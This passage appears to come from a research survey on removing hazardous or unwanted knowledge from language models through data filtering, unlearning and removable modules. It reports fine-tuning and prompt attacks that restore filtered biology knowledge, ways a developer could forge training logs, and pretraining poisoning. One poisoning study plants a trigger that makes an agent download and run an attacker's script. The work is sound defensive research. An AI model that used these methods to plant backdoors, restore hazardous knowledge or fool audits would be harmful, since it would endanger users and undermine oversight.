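| Model | WMDP biology, standard | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Much of the filtered models' score of about 40% on the standard test probably comes from test-taking tricks rather than remaining knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. For the middle column, O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Without the options to compare, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

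### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 specialist papers, including those the WMDP questions were based on. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states on hazardous text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

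This is a strong result compared with earlier defences, most of which failed within a few hundred steps. It is still a weak barrier in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full attack costs about $50 in rented computing time, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

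O'Brien and colleagues expect assembling the dataset to be the hardest part of such an attack. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on the 80,000 documents that their own classifier had rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, fine-tuning on these documents restored less knowledge than fine-tuning on specialist papers. An attacker who collects web pages by keyword may therefore need much more text than one who uses specialist papers.

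Several groups ran related tests in 2026, though none trained a larger language model than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make each model match an unfiltered one. Removing whole documents forced the attacker to use only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearning method RMU did, while removing individual medical words and phrases forced the attacker to use 13 times as much. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how the developer filters.

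In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on a filtered corpus and interleaved steps of gradient ascent to make the model worse at medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to undo this as to undo filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea, adding documents full of false biology to the final stage of training. They found no convincing benefit, and scores on hazardous knowledge sometimes rose.

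The least encouraging result comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who trained models on protein sequences instead of language. They left all viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, matched its unfiltered counterpart after at most $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But most viral protein sequences are public, so an attacker could also get the data for almost nothing.

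### Text the labels missed

On a test set of papers and web pages, the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught 98.2% of the hazardous documents (its *recall*), and 44.0% of what it flagged was hazardous (its *precision*). For every 1,000 hazardous documents, a filter with these rates would miss 18 and remove about 1,250 harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues appear to cite these figures for a classifier, but the figures describe the word list alone.

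Precision on ordinary web text may be much worse. Another version of the filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely hazardous than not. That version dropped 0.94% of the web pages, about a ninth of what the strong filter dropped using the word list alone. If the classifier is roughly right, most of what the strong filter removed was harmless. General scores barely fell, so removing that text seems to have done the models little harm.

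The misses are harder to count because the word list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test can't show how many hazardous pages the list missed. If the 98.2% recall does hold for the web, and the 0.94% (about 3.9 million documents) really were hazardous, the filter would have missed about 70,000 more. That is nearly three times the number of papers in the attacker's collection. The near-chance scores suggest that these models learned little from whatever the filter missed.

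Larger models may learn more from the same examples that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could stop becoming more effective as models grow if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of these examples. They also flipped some labels at random to test how labeling errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good to begin with, but extra errors mattered less when the labels were already poor.

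A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes more harmless text, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models could learn most of what they needed from the remaining text, though general performance still fell somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering in general works against some capabilities but is expensive, makes errors and can lower the quality of the data. Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better because of absorption.

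### The same facts in other documents

Even perfect document labels can't isolate every hazardous fact, because some appear in harmless documents. One page in Rathi and Radford's data is about growing vegetables in water, and mentions in passing that fresh produce can carry E. coli and salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or remove the whole page.

Rathi and Radford instead label every token, so their filter removes the medical words from the vegetable page and keeps the rest. They compared the two approaches by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. To match their largest model trained with document filtering, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the training compute. To match the one trained with token filtering, it would need less than 1/7,000. The token-filtered model scored about as well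 as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

This gap seems to arise because a model can learn a good deal of medicine from brief passages in documents about other subjects. I don't think better labels explain it, since the document classifier was, if anything, more accurate at its own task than the token classifier was (a combined precision and recall score of 0.94, against 0.89).

For example, Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents. A few of those documents contained short snippets of French, such as a quoted saying.

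### Working out what is missing

A model may also infer something that no remaining document states, such as the effect of pasteurisation on the invented Tarn virus. How often this happens is hard to measure, but two of the filtering experiments give some indication.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical words during training. In one, the model still reads the word but is never rewarded for predicting it. In the other, a blank replaces the word. They suspected that a model that reads the words could infer some of their meaning from the surrounding text. The results fit this suspicion, since an attacker needed about four times as much text to restore the knowledge when the words had been blanked out.

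Maiwald and colleagues' protein models give mixed evidence. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the model's performance fell mostly on those families. The model could not make up for the missing families by learning from the many other viruses in the data. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to exclude a narrow subject.

Predictions of mutation effects, however, improved after fine-tuning on measurements from non-viral proteins alone. The 3-billion-parameter model that had never seen a viral protein went from 0.141 to 0.214 on viral mutations, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, and 33% on a second set of tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead, so the exclusion still had some effect.

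General rules about proteins evidently transfer to viruses better than the details of one family transfer to another. Similarly, a model trained on text might infer how a class of viruses behaves more easily than it could infer the result of a particular survey. But none of these models reasons at length before answering, and a model that does is much more likely to combine scattered clues.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

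All the routes so far involve training, but a user can also supply the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had the abstract. The models answered the questions once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

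The filtered models did well when given the passage, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them when they were provided. A search tool would have the same effect as providing the passage, and agents that search the web routinely retrieve text this way.

This supports a more general argument that O'Brien and colleagues take from *Ununlearning*, a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. If a model can learn from its prompt, anyone who has the harmful information missing from its weights can restore it for the length of a conversation. Developers therefore still need to control the model's inputs and outputs after removing knowledge from its weights. The argument applies equally to filtering training data, removable modules and unlearning.

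A filtered model with circuit breaking often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes hazardous text from any source. Combining the two defences is therefore sensible for a model on a provider's servers. The combination is less useful for a model that anyone can download, because no defence in the study withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage containing the answer.

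This route is less worrying if a search engine can find the passage, because the attacker could then read it without the model, which adds limited help. The model's ability to use retrieved text also lets a provider serve trusted users from a restricted datastore, though neighbouring entries could still reveal a deleted fact.

### Will capable models rederive it anyway?

The discussion of Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM raised the broader objection that there is little point in excluding knowledge if future models can keep learning after release and work out what is missing themselves.

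According to one reply, the question is as much a problem for data filtering as for GRAM. If an attacker gave a model a huge amount of virology in its prompt so that it could derive weapon instructions, the provider could monitor the prompt and step in before the model produced them. The attacker would also have to pay for the model to process millions of tokens of virology, which an unrestricted model would already have learned. On this view, exclusion can make the attacker's job harder but not easier.

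Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the excluded knowledge has to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives a monitoring system much more to examine than a short question and a fluent answer.

I find this reply convincing for a model on a provider's servers, but much less so for one with public weights. Nobody monitors the prompts of a downloaded model, and its owner can add the excluded material to the weights permanently with one round of fine-tuning, instead of supplying it with every request. A model that learns continually has the same problem, because it would only have to read the virology once. The reply covers material read in the prompt but doesn't address continual learning.

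It also does not cover a model that rederives the knowledge with hardly any source material, which no experiment here tests. The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, so they provide very little evidence about what the strongest current models could reconstruct.

### Where exclusion costs an adversary most

Exclusion is least effective for short facts that are already published. In the open-book test, a single abstract was enough to bring the excluded knowledge back. Exclusion also does little for large, well-organised bodies of public data, as the $79 recovery of the protein model shows.

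Behaviours are also a poor target for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning, both complied with harmful requests to a similar degree (0.55 for the ordinary model and 0.56 for the filtered one, on a scale from 0 to 1). When the prompt instead included a few examples of compliance, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against the ordinary model's 0.67. The researchers suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant.

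Exclusion should work best for long procedures that depend on experience and that people rarely write down in full. If no full document exists, an attacker can't paste one in and would need experts to write the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point to the high cost of making WMDP, which covers only fairly harmless material. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

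If almost nobody has written a procedure down, an unfiltered model won't have learned much of it, so excluding it gains little. The best target for exclusion is probably knowledge that is written down but scattered across thousands of documents that are tedious to find and sort. A developer who trains on the whole web collects those pieces without trying. An attacker needs time and expertise to collect them again, and that need doesn't shrink just because computing gets cheaper.

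## How can exclusion be verified?

Researchers who test an exclusion method usually train the models themselves, so they know what each model learned and can build a never-saw model to compare it with. A publisher, regulator or customer often has only the provider's word that a source is excluded. Checking that claim involves three questions, about history, behaviour and serving:

- History: did the source stay out of the training of the weights that remain in use?
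- Behaviour: does the model act like a never-saw model?
- Serving: was the excluded part really off when the model answered a given request?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A provider could keep a newspaper's articles out of every part of a model except one expert, then leave that expert on by mistake. Or it could serve exactly the weights it promised, even though they were trained on reprints of the same articles.

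| | History | Behaviour | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Training records; unchanged weights | Comparison with a never-saw model | Proof of which weights and settings produced the answer |
| Developer | Can keep every record | Can train small never-saw models | Can inspect the running system |
| Auditor with access | Can re-run parts of the training | Can fine-tune the model and read its hidden states | Can compare the loaded weights with an approved copy |
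| Outside user | Can test for text planted in advance | Can ask questions | Depends on proof from the provider |

### Turning an attack into a number

The formal version of the never-saw standard is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishability from a retrained model. It requires that the chance of any set of outcomes with one model be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its chance with the other, plus $\delta$. Nobody can check every set, but an attack can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ by finding a single set that breaks this limit.

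Suppose an attack examines a model and guesses whether the source was in its original training data. Let $S$ be all the outcomes for which the attack answers "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it answers "yes" for models that trained on the source and then excluded it. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often it does so for never-saw models. The standard requires TPR to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, and rearranging gives

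$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the attack has a true positive rate of 8% and a false positive rate of 1%, and $\delta$ is close to zero, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The attack misses 92% of the models it is looking for, but it still rules out a claim that $\varepsilon$ is 1, which would allow a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at the same false positive rate.

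The auditor also needs enough models to measure the two rates precisely. With 100 models of each kind, the 95% confidence limits would be about 4% for the true positives and nearly 5% for the false positives, so the test would give no useful bound. A low bound never proves that exclusion worked, because a better attack might raise it.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published in July, built an audit on this principle:

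1. The auditor sets aside some batches of data and picks half of them at random.
2. The developer's program trains a model on the chosen half and the retain set, then unlearns the chosen half.
3. An attack uses the unlearned model's outputs to guess which batches were in the chosen half. It can skip batches it is unsure about.
4. The auditor repeats this many times and converts the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

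If unlearning works perfectly, about half the guesses are correct. On an image classifier, gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning gave a bound of 79.5, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone gave 81.5. At those values, the definition allows an outcome to be about $e^{80}$ times likelier under one model than the other, which is no guarantee. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method whose mathematical guarantee holds only for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex.

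Two methods whose guarantees cover neural networks had very small bounds. For one, the bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the target $\varepsilon$ to 100,000. A target that loose guarantees almost nothing, so either the method removes the data's influence far better than its guarantee requires or the attack is too weak to detect what remains. On a simple convex problem, where theory and measurement should agree more closely, a target of 10 gave a bound of about 2.5.

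The results also vary a lot between datasets. Gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17 on a small text model trained on Shakespeare. This audit takes too much computation to use on large language models, since testing one of the guaranteed methods took more than a thousand rounds of training and unlearning.

### Membership inference needs a control

Most audits of language models use *membership inference*, which takes less compute and tests whether a given document was in a model's training data. The usual evidence is a low loss on the document, because a model tends to predict text it has trained on unusually well. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue against judging these tests by average accuracy, because a test can do well on average without reliably identifying any single document. They recommend reporting how many training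 documents a test finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of documents outside the training data.

A formulaic press release may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a test based on loss may wrongly identify it as training data. Measuring how often a test makes this error requires documents that the model certainly never saw and that otherwise resemble the suspect document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that most such tests can't support an accusation in court because they don't meet this requirement.

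A publisher that prepares before anyone collects its text can later test whether a model was trained on that text, with a known false positive rate. It writes, say, 1,000 random sentences of the same kind and publishes only one, chosen at random. If a model wasn't trained on the published sentence, that sentence has exactly a 1% chance of ranking among the ten with the lowest loss. The published sentence, often called a canary, could also help to test a removable module. It should have an unusually low loss with the publisher's module on and rank like the 999 unpublished sentences with the module off. The publisher would need access to the model's token probabilities, and it can't use this method for an archive that is already online.

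Near-duplicates cause a different kind of error. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag documents that only resemble a training document. A model with one newspaper excluded could therefore fail the test because it had learned a similar report from another newspaper, even though the exclusion is supposed to allow that.

### Testing the test on a retrained model

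Researchers often judge unlearning by running a membership test on the forget set and on some unseen documents. If the test can't distinguish the two, they conclude that the model has forgotten. The usual score, AUC, is 0.5 in that case and close to 0 or 1 when the test can distinguish them.

In *Deletion You Can Check* (November 2026), Gulati and Wunder tried this test on models for which they already knew the right answer. They fine-tuned two small open models on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of those documents. Because the second versions were not fine-tuned on those 200, a valid test should give them an AUC close to 0.5.

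The AUC was about 0.47 for both models on scientific abstracts from the ArxivMIA benchmark. On passages from BookMIA, it was 0.122 for the Llama model and 0.257 for the Qwen model, so an auditor using BookMIA would have rejected a perfect deletion.

The comparison documents seem to be the cause. BookMIA sorts its passages by whether they were probably in a model's original training data, so its "unseen" passages come from a different pool of books than the deleted ones. Fine-tuning on 800 other passages from the same pool as the deleted ones probably made the deleted passages easier to predict too. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted passages with passages from that pool that they had left out of the fine-tuning, the Qwen figure rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They chose this comparison after seeing the first result and did not repeat it for Llama.

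They then judged three unlearning methods on Llama and ArxivMIA, where the test had proved valid. A model had to pass all of these checks at once:

- The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the deleted documents rises at least half as much as it does with exact retraining.
- The loss on the retained documents changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity on retained and new text rises by at most 10%.

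Exact retraining passed in all three runs, but none of the unlearning methods passed at any setting tried. Gradient ascent reached an AUC near 0.5 at four of the seven strengths tried, which would have passed a simpler audit. But perplexity on the retained documents had risen at least twelvefold in those models. Their AUC was near 0.5 because they could barely predict any text, including the deleted documents.

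In one control, fine-tuning on 200 new documents without deleting anything moved the loss on the forget set 13% as far as exact retraining did, so an auditor could easily mistake ordinary maintenance for deletion. The study covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and data added during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the three methods always fail.

Gulati and Wunder also tested whether an auditor who has copies of the model from before and after a deletion can tell which documents were deleted. The best detectors had an AUC above 0.99. However, if only one document is deleted for every 100 that are not, about half the documents flagged by a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate will not have been deleted. They estimated that between 37% and 79% of the documents flagged by the two best detectors would be ones that had been deleted.

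### Evidence that the provider creates

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, also from November, ask what a provider could show someone who requested a deletion. They propose measuring how much less likely the unlearned model is to give the original answers. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

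A deletion counts as auditable if the gap is clearly larger for the deleted records than for the retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional writers. No method was auditable while also forgetting the deleted records well, keeping other knowledge, and hiding from outsiders which records had been deleted.

The proposed remedy for methods with too small a gap is to train the model further until the gap on the deleted records reaches 6, meaning the probability of each answer token has fallen to about 1/400 on average. After this training, the gap separated deleted from retained records almost perfectly. But it also became weaker evidence, because the provider had trained the model to pass that test. A large gap shows that the provider changed the model's answers about the right records, but not that the knowledge is gone. The calculation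 also doesn't involve a model that never saw the records.

The extra training also made it easier for outsiders to spot the deleted records. To hide them, the system has the original model draft each answer, rejects any draft with a large gap between the two models, and has the original model try again with the rejected words barred. Because the model that learned the deleted data still writes every answer, that data can still influence answers even when the system keeps it from being stated. Users can't check the gap themselves because measuring it requires both models.

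### Reading the hidden states

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's hidden states whether a text belonged to the forget set (the data to be unlearned). The classifiers succeeded after every major unlearning method the researchers tried.

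To measure how much information survives, they train one classifier on the original model's hidden states and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to give the same predictions. The *residual knowledge* is

$$I_{\text{res}} = H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_1 + H_2\big]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about whether a text is in the forget set, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two classifiers' average losses, all in bits. If half the texts are in the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Classifiers that reduce the uncertainty to 0.59 bits would give a residual knowledge of 0.41 bits.

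The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely the model's answers match those of a model that never saw the excluded data, and higher is better.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
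| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The near-zero figure for the retrained model is the control for the others. The two measures can also rank unlearning methods differently. On a Gemma model, NPO had better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but about three times as much residual knowledge (0.23 bits against 0.07). Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge predicted the success of two attacks on unlearned models better than a standard membership test did. For fine-tuning attacks on Llama models, the correlation with attack success was 0.60 for residual knowledge and 0.41 for the membership test.

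A low score is weak evidence that unlearning worked, although a high score is good evidence that it is incomplete. RMU scored best, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it had hidden. RMU scrambles the hidden states, so the classifiers can detect little in them even if the weights still store the facts.

### Why the weights can't prove their own history

No test of a finished model can prove that its developer never used a source. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that different data could have produced the same weights. In the simplest case, a dataset contains two identical records, and training on either one gives the same model, so nobody can tell from the model which one the developer used.

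The argument extends to records that are not identical, because each training step uses the average gradient over a batch. Two batches with no documents in common can have nearly the same average, and this becomes more likely as batches grow. A dishonest developer could therefore forge the training log:

1. Find each step whose batch contained the excluded document.
2. Draw many other batches from the remaining data.
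3. Substitute the batch whose update comes closest to the original one.

A training log can be forged to omit a document while the weights stay the same. Thudi and colleagues forged single training steps this way for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The forged updates differed from the real ones by less than 0.0001, and by about a millionth with large batches. They conclude that a developer can only offer auditable evidence that it followed a particular procedure, and that neither the weights nor an ordinary log can prove that the document was excluded.

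How much a model's training history matters depends on why the source is being excluded. Two models with identical weights give identical answers, so someone worried about hazardous knowledge can ignore the history and test the model. But a writer who withdrew consent to training objects to the use of their work in training, whatever answers the model gives.

Training logs are harder to forge in practice than in principle. A verifier can repeat a logged step and compare the result with the recorded weights, allowing for small differences introduced by hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured those differences for several kinds of network, including transformers, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Existing forging methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful verifier would notice. Perfect forgeries may exist, but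 Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one made of valid data is computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

### What training records add

A log is more convincing if the developer commits to it before training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a verifier could re-run selected stretches of training from saved checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a safeguard against forgery. The developer computes a fingerprint of every document, a short code that changes completely if the document changes at all. The combined fingerprints determine the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the required order changes throughout, and the checkpoints no longer match it.

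The verifier can also test whether the model trained on the declared data at the times recorded in the log. A model predicts a batch unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier measures the loss on 1% of the documents at successive checkpoints. In experiments with GPT-2, this method detected logs spliced together from two training runs and logs that listed documents the developer had skipped. The new tests required about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

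Verifying exclusion is harder because the developer may have used documents missing from the log. When Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one stretch of training, the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running that stretch confirmed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, so their method can't yet detect copyright violations. If the extra data were in only one of the 18 stretches in their GPT-2 run, a verifier who re-ran three at random would have a one-in-six chance of finding it.

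Unlike the verifier in these experiments, a publisher knows which documents to look for. An auditor could measure the loss on the publisher's articles at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop, though reprints would also cause drops. Choi and colleagues did not test this method.

Developers may also refuse to show anyone their training data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to use such proofs to show that a model was trained on an authorised dataset, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning, with defences against two known forging methods. These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image network.

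For some removable modules, an auditor can avoid most of this work. If the developer of a basic FlexOlmo model published a fingerprint of the frozen public weights before the news owner joined, the auditor can remove the news expert and check that those weights still match the fingerprint. The other experts need fingerprints from their own owners. A match proves that the news owner's training didn't change those parts of the model, but it can't show whether the data originally used to train them contained copies of the articles. This check doesn't work for GRAM, whose core learns from some of the hazardous text by design.

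### Was the module off for this request?

Someone who downloads a model can delete the module and know that it is off, but a customer of an online service can't see which weights produced an answer. Asking the model about the excluded material is little help, because a correct answer could come from another source and a refusal could come from a filter.

The provider can start by signing the approved weights. A digital signature lets anyone with the file check that it comes from the signer and that nobody has altered it since. But the provider's servers could still run a different file.

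Attested hardware can let a customer check which software and weights a provider is running. A processor with a built-in secret key computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into its protected memory and signs it. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one an auditor approved. If the provider switches modules on and off for each request, the approved software must include the code that sets the switches, and the signed record must include the settings used for that request. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and the auditor, and attestation does not show how the weights were trained.

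Zero-knowledge proofs could do a similar job without special hardware. Liang and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, which prove that an output came from a model the provider had committed to. The provider would commit to the model with the module deleted, then prove that the customer's answer came from that model.

The system that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026 tests the committed model instead of individual answers. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the model's loss on those texts while keeping the weights secret. An auditor could choose passages from the excluded source and compare the losses with those of a suitable control. For the operations that Liang and colleagues measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters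 and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that speed, a provider could produce proofs for occasional spot checks but not for every answer.

### Which checks to run first

For a separable module, these checks are listed by how much assurance a pass gives:

1. Compare the remaining weights with fingerprints made before training on the source began. This is exact, but it works only if those weights stayed frozen.
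2. Search the training data of the remaining parts for the source and its near-duplicates, using records that the developer committed to in advance, and re-run some stretches of training.
3. If the shared weights could change, compare the model with a never-saw model, both before and after a relearning test. A smaller pair of models is better than no comparison.
4. Ask direct questions with the module on and off. A difference shows that the switch does something, but not that the knowledge is absent from the other weights.

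Even if the module passes these checks, the serving system needs a separate one, preferably attestation that covers the switch settings. A system that uses a datastore needs the first two checks on its model's weights, along with an audit like Raeesi and Roed's for answers that remain in neighbouring entries after a source is excluded.

An unlearned model has no untouched weights to compare, so the order is different:

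1. Run a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's, which asks about facts left out of the fine-tuning. Try several training settings, and give a never-saw model the same treatment.
2. Run membership, loss and general-ability tests together on one model, after confirming that a retrained model passes them.
3. Train classifiers on the hidden states, with a retrained model as the control. Reject the model if they find much more than they do in the control, but don't accept it on this evidence alone.
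4. Measure the gap between the original and unlearned models. This shows only that the provider changed the model's answers about the right records.
5. Ask direct or multiple-choice questions, which can't tell a model that lacks an answer from one that withholds it.

If an unlearning method comes with a mathematical guarantee, the auditor should first confirm that the guarantee's assumptions hold for the model being audited. The provider also has to show that it is serving the unlearned weights, since it may still have the original model on the same servers.

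## Does exclusion protect against untrusted or poisoned sources?

An audit starts from a source that somebody has already decided to exclude. With *poisoning*, where an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves, the developer usually doesn't know which documents are harmful, or whether any are. Poisoned sources are also a concern because of what they make the model believe or do, perhaps on unrelated requests, whereas the concern with a hazardous subject is what the model knows.

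Some untrusted sources are easy to identify. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up a large share of web text in several less common languages, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A developer may reasonably want to know how a model's answers in Uyghur would change without state media. When a harmful source is hidden, the developer has to limit the harm it can do before anyone suspects it, then remove it once someone does.

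### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. These documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, so that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared.

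The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The extra clean text therefore didn't protect the larger models.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents stated a false rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The rule was that file paths containing "anthropic" require a command that downloads and runs the attacker's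 script.

The 4-billion-parameter agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path, and the 0.6-billion-parameter agent did so for 13.1%. Neither agent issued it on a test set of ordinary command-line requests.

This attack used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report 2,500 documents at a poisoning rate 200 times lower, which implies about 500,000 at the full rate. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, a single 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents may be enough only for simple behaviours such as writing gibberish. Still, 500,000 documents are only a thousandth of the corpus, and a filter would have to recognise them among ordinary technical notes.

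### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can limit the effect of poisoned documents without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list. As in SISA, each model trains on a separate part, or partition, of the data, and the system returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a partition based only on that example's content, so an attacker can't move other examples between partitions by adding new ones.

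Adding or removing one example changes one partition, so it changes at most one vote. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and its closest rival has $n_2$, no attacker who changes up to

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

votes can change the result. Here $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

Suppose 100 models vote, with 60 for answer A, 30 for answer B and 10 for other answers. The attacker does best by turning votes for A into votes for B, since each one reduces the lead by two:

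| Votes changed | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | A wins |
| 14 | 46 | 44 | A wins |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | The tie-break rule decides |
| 16 | 44 | 46 | B wins |

Changing any 14 votes therefore can't alter the result. This guarantee covers 14 planted examples but only seven edited ones, because an edit can affect two partitions, the one that loses the old version and the one that gains the new version. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers triggered backdoors, provided the trigger works only because of poisoned training data.

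The number of planted documents the method can guarantee protection against never exceeds half the number of models. To rule out harm from 250 planted documents whatever the tie-break rule, a developer would need at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 1/501 of the data. On easy tasks, models can remain accurate even when the data is split this finely. Levine and Feizi used 1,200 partitions for handwritten digits and classified 95.9% of the images correctly, with at least half the test images protected against 448 changes to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.7%. The number of changes against which half the images were protected also fell, from nine to five, because the weaker models agreed less often.

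The calculation assumes that one bad document gives the attacker full control of a model, which is very pessimistic. If an attacker needed 250 documents in each partition, changing 16 votes would take 4,000 documents. But nobody has measured how many documents an attacker would need for models trained on small partitions.

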